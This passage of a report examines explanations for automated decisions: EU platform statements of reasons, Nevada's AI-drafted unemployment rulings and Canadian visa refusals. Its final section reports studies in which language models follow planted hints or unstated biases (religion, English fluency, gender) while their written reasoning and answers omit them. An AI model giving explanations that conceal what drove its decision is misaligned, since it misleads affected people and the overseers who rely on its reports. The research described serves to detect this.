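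Some statements also arrived late. Half of X's statements reached the database more than 30.9 days after the decision, and half of TikTok's took more than 17.6 days. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube typically filed within about a day.

Trujillo and colleagues are careful about the causes, because their data can't show whether a mismatch comes from a mistake, a different reading of the rules or a different way of counting. The data also can't show which source is right, or reveal an action that a platform left out of both.

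### Bad incentives or a bad form

The studies broadly agree that the statements contain too little information. According to Ranucci and colleagues, *Big data, small answers* (Groesch and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the platforms it analyzed gave no meaningful information beyond the minimum category label. Papaevangelou and Votta complain that platforms give their grounds in a "quasi-machinist way" that conveys little or nothing.

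One explanation is that platforms have no incentive to be more specific. A specific reason takes effort to write and gives the user something to dispute, while a statement general enough to fit every case can't be wrong. Platforms can also argue, with some justification, that precise reasons teach spammers what to change. And since nobody has defined "reasonably possible," each platform mostly decides for itself how specific to be. Kaushal and colleagues warn that platforms can use the database to give the appearance of compliance.

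Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the form for platforms' use of the catch-all category. Most of the form's categories name harms, such as violence or fraud, but platforms' terms also include rules about verifying sellers, formatting advertisements and opening accounts. If a marketplace suspends a seller for not sending in identity documents, no category of harm really fits, so it has to choose the catch-all.

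The categories also overlap. The keywords for the catch-all include nudity and age restrictions, which could equally belong under more specific categories. More fundamentally, anyone who breaks a platform's rule against fraud has also broken its terms, so the platform can truthfully choose either the fraud category or the catch-all, and the form gives no rule for choosing between them.

Ranucci and colleagues then tried to show that a classifier that can't be penalized would also use the catch-all. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort passages from 447 policy documents into the database's categories. The documents covered 31 services, including Facebook and Wikipedia. Of the 6,225 labels the model assigned, 21.4 percent were the catch-all, more than any other category. Because a language model can't be fined, the researchers take this as a sign that the form itself leads people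 to choose the catch-all.

That evidence is weak, as the researchers largely acknowledge. One of them labeled 75 passages by hand and agreed with only 12 percent of the model's catch-all labels that could be checked. Where she disagreed, she mostly chose a more specific category, which if anything suggests that a careful reader can often find one that fits. The overlap in the form is much better evidence, because anyone can see it without a model.

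The form probably explains much of the vagueness in the category field, because platforms can choose only from the categories it offers. The catch-all was the most common category in the Commission's September 2026 figures, and Snapchat had used it for 93 percent of its statements in the second half of 2025. Laziness may also account for some of this.

The form can't explain what platforms write in the free-text field, however, and incentives or indifference are a better explanation. Platforms have 5,000 characters to describe the facts of a case, and no list of harms limits what they can write. AliExpress used the same form and wrote about the actual product. Google Shopping had identified the rule in another field, so its systems held more information than it put in the facts.

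Both Ranucci and colleagues and Trujillo and colleagues recommend making more fields mandatory. That could help for fields with a fixed list of options, such as the one Ranucci and colleagues propose for the kind of rule the platform enforced, which would separate the seller without identity documents from the seller of fake medicine. But the facts field has been mandatory from the start, and platforms filled it with boilerplate. Another mandatory text box would probably produce more of it unless someone reads a sample of the answers and penalizes uninformative ones.

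Platforms could easily use language models to make the text look better. Ranucci and colleagues report that two research teams have already used them to match statements of reasons to passages in platforms' terms. If a platform did the same before sending each notice, the user would get a plausible clause instead of a general reference to the terms. But the clause might have played no part in the decision, as with a reason that a model finds for an insurer's refusal. A model that moderates under a written policy at least has the rule available when it decides.

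### Using a reason to challenge a decision

A user who gets a statement has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. It must also give reasons for its answer, and it can't leave that answer entirely to software. Article 17 doesn't require human involvement in the original decision.

The user can also go to an independent dispute body, certified by a national regulator, for free or for a nominal fee. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The decision isn't binding, though, and users can go to court at any point.

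One of the first court rulings on Article 17 concerned Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher who shared a post on X in October 2023 about criticism of an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. X then made his account harder to find in searches, apparently because its systems had connected the post with child sexual exploitation. He had to discover the restriction himself. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated Article 17 by failing to give him a proper statement of reasons, and found that it had not given him an adequate way to communicate with the company. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the same court ruled that he was entitled to meaningful information about the automated decision.

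If X had told Mekić at the start that it had linked that particular post to child exploitation, he could have replied immediately that the post was about legislation. A general statement that he had violated X's terms would have left him guessing which post was the problem. Before the DSA, platforms could often demote users in this way without telling them anything, so even a poor statement is some improvement when users can't otherwise see the restriction.

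But a lawsuit over one account is a slow way to enforce a duty that platforms must meet billions of times a year. Mekić was also an unusually capable plaintiff, with a professional interest in digital rights. The ruling doesn't settle whether a template such as Google Shopping's is specific enough, because he complained that X had failed to explain itself properly at all.

The dispute bodies handle more cases, though still very few. According to the Commission, in the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. In the following six months, the three platforms filed about 406 million statements. If the volume was similar in both periods, the bodies reviewed fewer than one dispute per 200,000 statements.

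Users choose which decisions to dispute, so the 52 percent isn't an error rate for all moderation, just as American insurers' reversal rates aren't error rates for all refusals. It may not measure errors among the disputed decisions either. The Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, includes default decisions in its totals. It issues these in the user's favor when the platform doesn't hand over the content, so they don't show that the original removal was wrong.

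Comparing users who received specific reasons with users who received templates would be more informative. If reasons help, the first group should file better complaints and win more often, at least where the platform made a real mistake. Platforms already have to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. They could also give fuller explanations to a random group of users and report the results, at little cost. Comparing AliExpress with Facebook wouldn't show whether reasons help, because a seller disputing a product listing is in a very different position from someone disputing a suspended account.

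Even a perfect explanation is of limited use if the user can't respond to it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. If that is right, someone in Mekić's position could know exactly which post the platform had misunderstood and still be unable to explain the mistake in an appeal. Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, and the Commission's finding was not a final decision.

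The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine under the law, €120 million, two years later. It penalized X for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data, but not for its statements of reasons. X's implausible statements would have been a comparatively easy target, because the Commission could have found most of the contradictions in X's own filings.

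The penalty over researchers' access could still affect the reasons platforms give. A researcher with a random sample of a few thousand removed posts and the notices users received could check whether each notice describes the post correctly and whether the platform left similar posts online. Neither check is possible with the billions of statements in the database.

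## Public decisions drafted by software in Nevada and Canada

Nevada's unemployment agency began working with Google in September 2023 on a language model that would draft its rulings on appeals, including the reasons. Someone refused benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence from each side and issues a written decision within 30 days. Online platforms can restrict a post without anyone looking at it, but a Nevada referee still has to sign every ruling. The value of the reasons therefore depends a lot on what the referee does before signing.

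Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) had good reason to want faster rulings. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, and more than 40,000 appeals accumulated, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan in September 2024. The model receives the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence, and retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. It then drafts a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim, with an analysis. The referee signs and issues the draft if they agree with it. Otherwise, they revise it and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

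That last step gives referees a reason to agree with the draft. Signing it takes no further work, while revising it means rewriting the ruling and setting off an inquiry. DETR presumably wants the inquiry to find faults in the model rather than in the referee, but a busy referee may still prefer to avoid it.

DETR expected the tool to cut the work on a ruling from about three hours to five minutes, but that estimate leaves out most of the checking. A spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, the process takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool could save more than two hours on a three-hour ruling but nothing on the simplest ones.

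Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings DETR wants are possible only "if the review is very cursory." This seems too strong for complicated cases, because checking a ruling usually takes less time than writing one. But a hearing can last five hours, and at 150 words a minute its transcript would run to 45,000 words, which nobody can read in half an hour.

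The referee has to rely on remembering the hearing. DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, fairly points out that the referees "were there." Cigna's doctors had never met the patients whose claims they refused. A referee who heard a witness testify has a decent chance of noticing that the draft gets the testimony wrong. Memory is less help in catching an exhibit page the model missed or a statute it misapplied.

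### Whether Nevada has used the tool

Accounts conflict on when the tool went into use, or whether it has. In May 2025 Stanfield described it to Route Fifty as already working, and said that the draft took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five. Later in 2025, *Transforming Public Service*, an award entry that the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) submitted to the association of state chief information officers, claimed that the tool had cut turnaround time by up to 75 percent. In March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that DETR planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks," after disappointing accuracy had delayed it.

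The later account is more believable. It draws on an interview with DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, who said that teaching the model to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought." He had no obvious motive to make the project look late. The award entry is promotional and careless in places. For example, it cites timeliness above Justice Department benchmarks, but the Labor Department is the federal agency that oversees unemployment insurance. The 2025 figures may describe tests on old appeals.

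The tool also can't have cleared most of the backlog. Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract, that fewer than 5,000 appeals remained. Stanfield said in 2025 that DETR had "pretty much caught up."

*Wrong answers, faster*, a spring 2026 opinion column in the Nevada Independent, treats the tool as launched, but it seems to take its facts from the March report. The tool may well be in use, but there is no public evidence of how good its reasons are. By late 2026, DETR did not appear to have published how many rulings the tool had drafted, how often referees had changed them, or any of the rulings.

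According to DETR, two state workers take part in each case, and a committee was to look for bias and invented facts, meeting weekly during development and quarterly afterwards. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents when DETR tested it on old appeals. Sewell says that DETR has fixed both problems. The use of AI in an appeal doesn't require the claimant's consent.

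The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct. This measures outcomes, so a draft that correctly denies benefits under the wrong statute could pass, even though the claimant would get a false explanation. Amy Perez, who worked on modernizing unemployment systems for the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should deploy such a tool only if it is at least as good as a human, but DETR has not said how often its staff would agree with rulings that referees wrote unaided.

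### Findings that a court won't reopen

A claimant who loses can go to a Nevada district court, but Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. That rule makes sense when the referee has watched the witnesses and decided whom to believe, but if the referee signs a draft without reading it, the court defers to a finding that no person made.

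Suppose a restaurant fires a waiter for missing a shift. He testifies that he phoned his manager beforehand, and she denies it. The software drafts a finding that the manager is more credible because her account was consistent, and the referee signs it without considering who was more credible. The waiter will find it very hard to overturn that finding, because the manager's testimony supports it and the reason sounds sensible.

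Carmona worries about a referee relying on a fact the model invented. The waiter might have a better chance in that case, since courts that defer on facts generally still look for some evidence behind them, and he could point to the transcript to show there was none. A draft that picks the wrong side of a real conflict in the evidence is more dangerous, because a reader couldn't find the mistake by checking the draft against the file.

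It may also be hard to tell afterwards whether the model or the referee made an error, according to Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has tested AI tools for legal research. DETR could make this easier by keeping every draft with the signed ruling. Comparing the two would also give some idea of whether referees read the drafts. If tests suggested that ten in every hundred drafts reached the wrong result, and referees changed only one in every hundred, at least nine in every hundred signed rulings would be wrong.

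### Canadian visa refusals

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), handles far more cases than Nevada's referees, and its officers usually decide them without a hearing. It had 2.1 million applications pending at the end of 2025 (Mach, 2026, *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*). An immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites internal figures suggesting officers spend less than two minutes on each application for a temporary stay.

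Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook, which extracts an applicant's details from the department's case system, can reduce pages of documents to a few lines, and helps officers prepare their reasons. IRCC describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that uses no AI to make decisions and recommends nothing, according to Karas and Asadi (2026) in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. IRCC separately uses models built from past decisions to sort visitor-visa applications. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the models can automatically approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications, but only an officer can refuse an application.

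Most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021. Abigail Ocran had challenged the refusal of her study permit, arguing that the reasons were contradictory and read as if no human had written them. An IRCC official then confirmed in an affidavit that officers had used Chinook in her case.

Canadian judges review such refusals under *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision. A reasonable decision must rest on a "rational chain of analysis" and be justified in relation to the facts and the law. The reasons must also address the applicant's main points. As in *State Farm*, a court may not fill a gap with reasons of its own. But under *Vavilov*, judges must also consider the setting, and visa officers face so many applications that their reasons can be short.

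*Khosravi* (2023) shows how short an adequate explanation can be. Kimia Khosravi, an Iranian engineer with an MBA, had left the oil and gas industry to work in tourism. She applied to study hotel management in Toronto so that she could build a resort on her family's land, and explained all of this in her study plan. The officer refused her application in three stock sentences, saying that she had already studied at a higher level, that the course seemed redundant, and that its cost was unreasonable. The Federal Court set the refusal aside. Justice Sébastien Grammond thought that the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence," why a hotel course was redundant for a tour guide with an engineering background.

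Imran Ilyas, a Pakistani businessman who wanted to visit Canada to explore opening an education business, received even less explanation. The officer's whole analysis was that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated." In court, the government's lawyers suggested that he should have supplied an itinerary or similar documents. The Federal Court (2025) accepted that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to guess at the officer's reasoning and sent the application to a different officer.

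In *Safarian*, another case in which the notes appeared to come largely from Chinook, the Federal Court called boilerplate "not in itself objectionable," provided the officer had considered the facts of the case. Judges compare stock sentences with the applicant's file, because a sentence about redundant studies may fit one applicant and make no sense for another.

Applicants have had much less success challenging the software. Ilyas noted that three entries in his file had the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and argued that Chinook had probably decided alone. The judge found no evidence of that, and the file identified an officer by number. In two earlier cases, *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, the court also refused to infer unfairness from the use of Chinook. Karas (2026) explains in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to show what difference the tool made but often can't get the information they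 need to do so.

That is a weakness in the case law. In *Mehrara*, the court overturned a refusal because the officer had not engaged with detailed evidence about the applicant's career plans, so the court did not need the material Chinook had generated. But it warned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. If Chinook had left Khosravi's career change out of its summary, the officer's stock sentence would have been a reasonable response to what was on the screen, but a judge would need to see the summary to know that.

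### Sending out the officer's notes

IRCC now sends applicants more of its reasoning without waiting for a lawsuit. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, it has included the officer's decision note with most temporary-resident refusals since July 29, 2025, and most permanent-resident refusals since May 26, 2026. It may remove private or security-sensitive parts of the note. Applicants who go to court should still ask for the complete reasons so the court can check whether anything is missing.

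A note is only as informative as the officer makes it. Ilyas would have learned almost nothing from his four-sentence note, which added little to the refusal letter. Two days after the policy began, a critic quoted in BUILA's *Canada IRCC adds officer decision notes to visa refusals* called the first examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level." Still, receiving the note with the refusal saves the applicant a step, and officers may write a little more carefully if they know the applicant will read it.

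A language model could easily write the explanation that Khosravi's officer left out. The refusal would mention the tour-guide work, the land in northern Iran and the difference between guiding tourists and running a hotel, and explain why the course was redundant anyway. Judges would find such a refusal much harder to set aside. Justice Grammond inferred from the missing explanation that the officer "simply did not consider the facts." That inference fails if a model can generate a discussion of the study plan for an officer who hasn't read it.

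### A refusal for the wrong job

Specific reasons can also expose a mistake. In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of aging who was doing research at McMaster University. IRCC said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed, and described those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. She had never done any of this or mentioned it in her application, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which relays Toronto Star reporting.

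The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI in reviewing the application. According to a passage quoted on Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the letter also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer asked how any human could have read that description and thought it matched his client. He requested reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

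If the officer did refuse her because of those duties, the AI summary led to the refusal by describing an immunologist as an electrician, without recommending anything. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, promises that its tools "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications," and IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding. Those promises offer little protection if a model can still supply the facts on which the officer decides. Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, similarly objects that the way IRCC's other tools present information can lead an officer to one outcome.

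Adé could challenge the refusal quickly because the letter listed the invented duties. Had the officer written only that her duties did not match the occupation, Adé could not have known that IRCC had confused her work with someone else's or made it up. When a refusal rests on a false premise, a specific reason is far more useful to the applicant than a vague one because it reveals the error. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, and applicants who received only stock phrases may have suffered the same mistake without finding out.

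A made-up citation does not prove that AI was involved. In November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a tribunal's decision to strip a man named Horvath of refugee status. The tribunal had quoted a nonexistent ruling on the point it had to decide. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that nobody raised AI in the case and that Horvath's own lawyer attributed the error to carelessness. The tribunal directs its members not to use AI to write decisions.

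### Whether the official has to do the thinking

Judges in Canada, like those in the United States, mostly review the text of a decision. A generated text that fits the evidence and answers the applicant's arguments could pass that review even if the official never thought about them. Lawyers disagree about whether such a text should be enough.

Pasquale opposes Nevada's plan to have a model draft decisions. One defense of the plan is that the model resembles a law clerk, who drafts opinions for a judge to sign. He replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text. That reply is not very convincing, because the way a model produces an analysis doesn't settle whether the analysis is sound. He also replies that even a clerk's summary would not be good enough.

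He relies for this on *Tickner v Chapman*, which concerned a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The judges accepted that staff could help the minister learn what the submissions contained, but he had to evaluate them himself. Because the ruling depended on the minister's statutory duty, it doesn't automatically apply to every official who signs a letter.

*Tickner* is also a stronger argument against Chinook than against Nevada's tool. A Nevada referee who sits through the hearing, decides who should win and then has a model write the ruling has still considered the case, but a visa officer who decides from a few lines on a spreadsheet may have considered only a summary of the application. Justice Grammond came close to saying this in *Khosravi* when he warned that a tool which gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application could make the decision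 unreasonable. However, Nevada's model recommends who should win as well as writing the ruling.

Pasquale accepts that nobody can read everything. In another Australian case, where the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, he would require the minister to consider only the core arguments. If there are too many cases even for that, he would have the government appoint more people to decide them. Hiring them may cost less than it sounds. If a government received one million visa applications a year, spending ten minutes on each instead of two would take about 133,000 extra hours, which would require 67 more full-time officers.

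Pasquale discusses Adam Samaha's defense of some rubber-stamping. Samaha also sees it as a second-best response to overwork and legal constraints. The argument for it is strongest when the drafter is better at the job than the signer. If Nevada's model were right more often than its referees, a tired referee who kept overruling it would make the rulings worse. The state would first need to show that the model is right more often, using a test in which the people judging the rulings don't know who wrote them.

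In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping examines what US law would require of the generated text itself. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence. Ping argues that a model would have to use the evidence accurately, explain its decision in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, and describe the steps it actually took. Agencies could ask a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. In early tests on simple arithmetic and logic problems, this improved accuracy and reduced invented facts.

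Ping doubts that having a model write out its steps is enough. Models sometimes reason well and then depart from that reasoning at the last step, and writing out the steps can make a made-up explanation harder to detect because the model becomes more confident with each one. Much of the research on this predates current models, which reason far better. The requirement to describe the actual steps is the most demanding of the three, and experiments are needed to determine whether written steps meet it. Courts may not require that much. Ping bases the requirement on the *Chenery* rule against justifying a decision after the fact, but a model's reasons would be issued in the same document as the ruling.

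Another possible challenge exists in Britain and Australia, where courts can overturn a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that he or she exercised no discretion. Pasquale notes that the United States has no such doctrine. The applicant would still have to prove this kind of reliance, and the Chinook cases suggest that doing so is difficult.

### Checking whether reviewers read the drafts

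Samaha considered using "thoughtfulness audits" to find out whether officials think before they sign, but had doubts about them. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, and even random audits cost money. The people who want audits often can't order them. A court, for example, can decide who has authority to rule on a case but can't easily run a program to inspect how that person works.

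Software makes verification somewhat easier. A case system can record whether an officer opened the study plan, how long it stayed open and what the officer changed in the draft. Such records can show that someone did not think about a case, as Cigna's did, but they cannot prove that someone did, since a person can look at a page while thinking about something else.

A more direct check is to plant errors. DETR already runs its tool on old appeals, so it could give referees drafts that cite the wrong statute or ignore an exhibit, the two faults it found in testing, and count how many of the errors the referees catch. If they caught 140 of 200, the estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, give or take about 6 points. The test would have to take place during ordinary work, without referees knowing which drafts contained errors, and DETR would have to stop those drafts before they reached a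 claimant. Neither Nevada nor IRCC appears to have published such a test.

Reviewers would probably miss some errors. Ping describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for more information, and notes that office workers with high confidence in AI do less critical thinking. But this doesn't show how often a referee who conducted the hearing would miss an error.

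DETR could also test whether referees catch more errors if they decide before seeing the draft. It could randomly assign half of them to record an outcome first and compare the two groups. Writing a full ruling first would eliminate the time savings, but noting the outcome and the main facts behind it right after the hearing would take only a few minutes. The notes would also give DETR a record of what each referee thought before seeing the draft.

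## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons reveal how it decided

A referee who reads all of a model's draft can check whether its reasons fit the file, but not whether those reasons influenced its recommendation. Researchers can test this far more directly on a model than on an official, because they can give the model the same case a hundred times, change one fact and count how often the decision changes.

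The results of experiments on a model's stated reasons depend on which text they test. Before answering, most current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model chooses each word based on the words before it, so the chain of thought can affect the decision. If someone asks for reasons afterwards, the model writes an explanation, which comes too late to affect that decision. The letter to the claimant may summarize either text, or a second model may write the letter given only the file and the outcome.

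Training a model to write convincing explanations doesn't necessarily make them true. Developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers that score well, often with scores from people or from a reward model, a program that imitates people's ratings. A rater can see whether an explanation is clear and fits the file, but not what caused the decision, so a convincing false explanation can score as well as a true one. A true but embarrassing explanation, such as that a claimant's clumsy English counted against her, might well score lower. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful.

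A model can even learn a rule together with a false account of it. *Pando* (2026) trained small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, teaching some to add a rationale that matched the rule and others to add one that didn't. It kept only models that were more than 95 percent accurate, so a wrong rationale evidently doesn't stop a model from learning the rule.

### Planting a cue

In the best-known test, researchers give a model a hint that points to a wrong answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied it to 12 reasoning models. Each model answered a multiple-choice exam question, then answered it again with a hint, such as that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, the hint had presumably changed its answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning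 acknowledged relying on the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 cases in which they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for bigger models. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent of those that claimed to come from the professor, and 35.5 percent of those that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

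Yanda Chen and colleagues had found much lower acknowledgment rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), at 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but the increase is not good evidence of progress because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

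The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young also used a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words and left only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This method put the rate at which models acknowledged the professor at 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 percent. Apparently the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't acknowledge relying on the professor's opinion. A refusal letter can likewise list a fact among the evidence considered without stating that it decided the case.

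By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in the answer shown to the user only about 28.6 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. In either case, an agency that keeps only the letter loses the reasoning, which is more informative.

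Training a model to reason in writing seems to make its explanations more likely to mention what influenced its answer. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from benefit claims. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that the test becomes less useful as models learn to resist the hints. If a hint no longer changes the answer, the reasoning has no influence to leave out.

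### Changing one fact in a benefits claim

Researchers can also test a model's reasons without planting a hint. In a counterfactual test, they change one fact already in the case, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never mentioned gender.

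The same test works on a benefits claim. Suppose a model decides claims for a hardship payment. One claimant's March payslip is missing, her record of job applications has a two-week gap, and her covering letter is in halting English, which the rules treat as irrelevant. The agency runs her file through the model 100 times and gets 70 refusals. It then makes one change at a time to the file and runs each new version 100 times.

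| Change to the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect on the decision | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | | |
| Add the March payslip | 66 | 0.004 | 95% |
| Fill the gap in job applications | 40 | 0.19 | 60% |
| Rewrite the covering letter in fluent English | 30 | 0.34 | 0% |

The third column uses the measure that Matton and colleagues chose, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the shares of refusals and payments before the change (*p*) with those after it (*p′*) by adding up *p′* ln(*p′*/*p*). For the covering letter, that gives

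0.30 × ln(0.30/0.70) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ −0.25 + 0.59 = 0.34.

A value of zero means the change made no difference. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the effects and how often the explanations cite each fact. A perfectly faithful model would score 1. This one scores about −0.98, because it cites the payslip most and the English never. Three facts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions. Three models, now several generations old, scored 0.56 to 0.75 on questions designed to bring out social bias and 0.30 to 0.50 on medical exam questions.

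A reviewer who compared the hardship refusal with the file would find nothing wrong, because the payslip is missing. But if the claimant sends it in, the model will probably refuse her again. The drop from 70 refusals to 66 could easily be chance. As with the benefits officer who disliked a neighborhood, the stated reason is a real defect that made little difference to the decision.

The agency could automatically test every reason in a decision letter by correcting the stated problem and running the file again. Finding an influence that the letter leaves out is harder, because someone has to think of it first. The test must also change only that influence. For example, a fluent covering letter may also state the facts more clearly, so to test the effect of fluency, the agency should try one in halting English that states them just as clearly.

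Trained caution can also influence a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasons. Matton and colleagues gave models a story about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and two OpenAI models explained that the story was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, those two often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The story was still ambiguous, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for their earlier answers. A model that has learned to be careful about disability might similarly reject a disabled claimant's file for "insufficient evidence" when it would have decided someone else's case on the same evidence.

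### Influences nobody thought to look for

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. An attribute counts as an unstated influence if flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain, and the model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

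Researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It never cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

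An ordinary discrimination audit might miss some of these influences. Three models were 2 to 5 points more likely to approve loans for applicants with better English, and two of those also favored a formal tone. The unstated effects of gender all favored women, and those of race or ethnicity all favored minorities. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found that language models favored female and Black candidates, though they penalized disabled ones.

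A shift of 3.7 percentage points means that if 100,000 people with a minority religion applied, the model would approve about 3,700 more of them than if they belonged to the majority religion. Religion made no difference to most applicants, so a letter that leaves it out may be entirely accurate for them. The letter is false for the few applicants whose outcome it changed, and they can't tell that it is.

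The effects are approximate. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and changing one attribute sometimes changed others or produced an unlikely person. The software that checked whether the reasoning cited an attribute agreed with human readers 84 percent of the time. But when the researchers gave a model secret biases, their method found 85 percent of them.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated influences, partly because its reasoning mentioned demographic facts so often. In the loan task, it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." The method treats such a dismissal as citing the fact. A model could therefore write that religion is irrelevant, give it weight anyway and pass the test, so Grok's good result is weaker evidence of faithful reasons than it looks.

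### Tasks that need real reasoning

One reply to these results is that a model's failure to mention a cue matters little when the task is hard. A model can follow a professor's hint without taking any steps, so there may be nothing to write down. But if it can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the actual work. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the related view that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

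The reply is persuasive for calculations. Suppose a model has to average a claimant's irregular wages over 13 weeks and compare the result with an income limit. If its reasoning counts one week twice and gets a figure above the limit, that mistake very probably caused the refusal. An official who reads the reasoning can find and correct the mistake.

This argument is less persuasive for judgments. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer, but point out that the text need not contain everything the model uses. In their loan example, the debts may have mattered in both decisions, while the applicant's religion affected how much weight they got. Unstated factors could affect many official decisions in the same way, including whether a claimant had a good excuse or whether a waiter is more credible than his manager.

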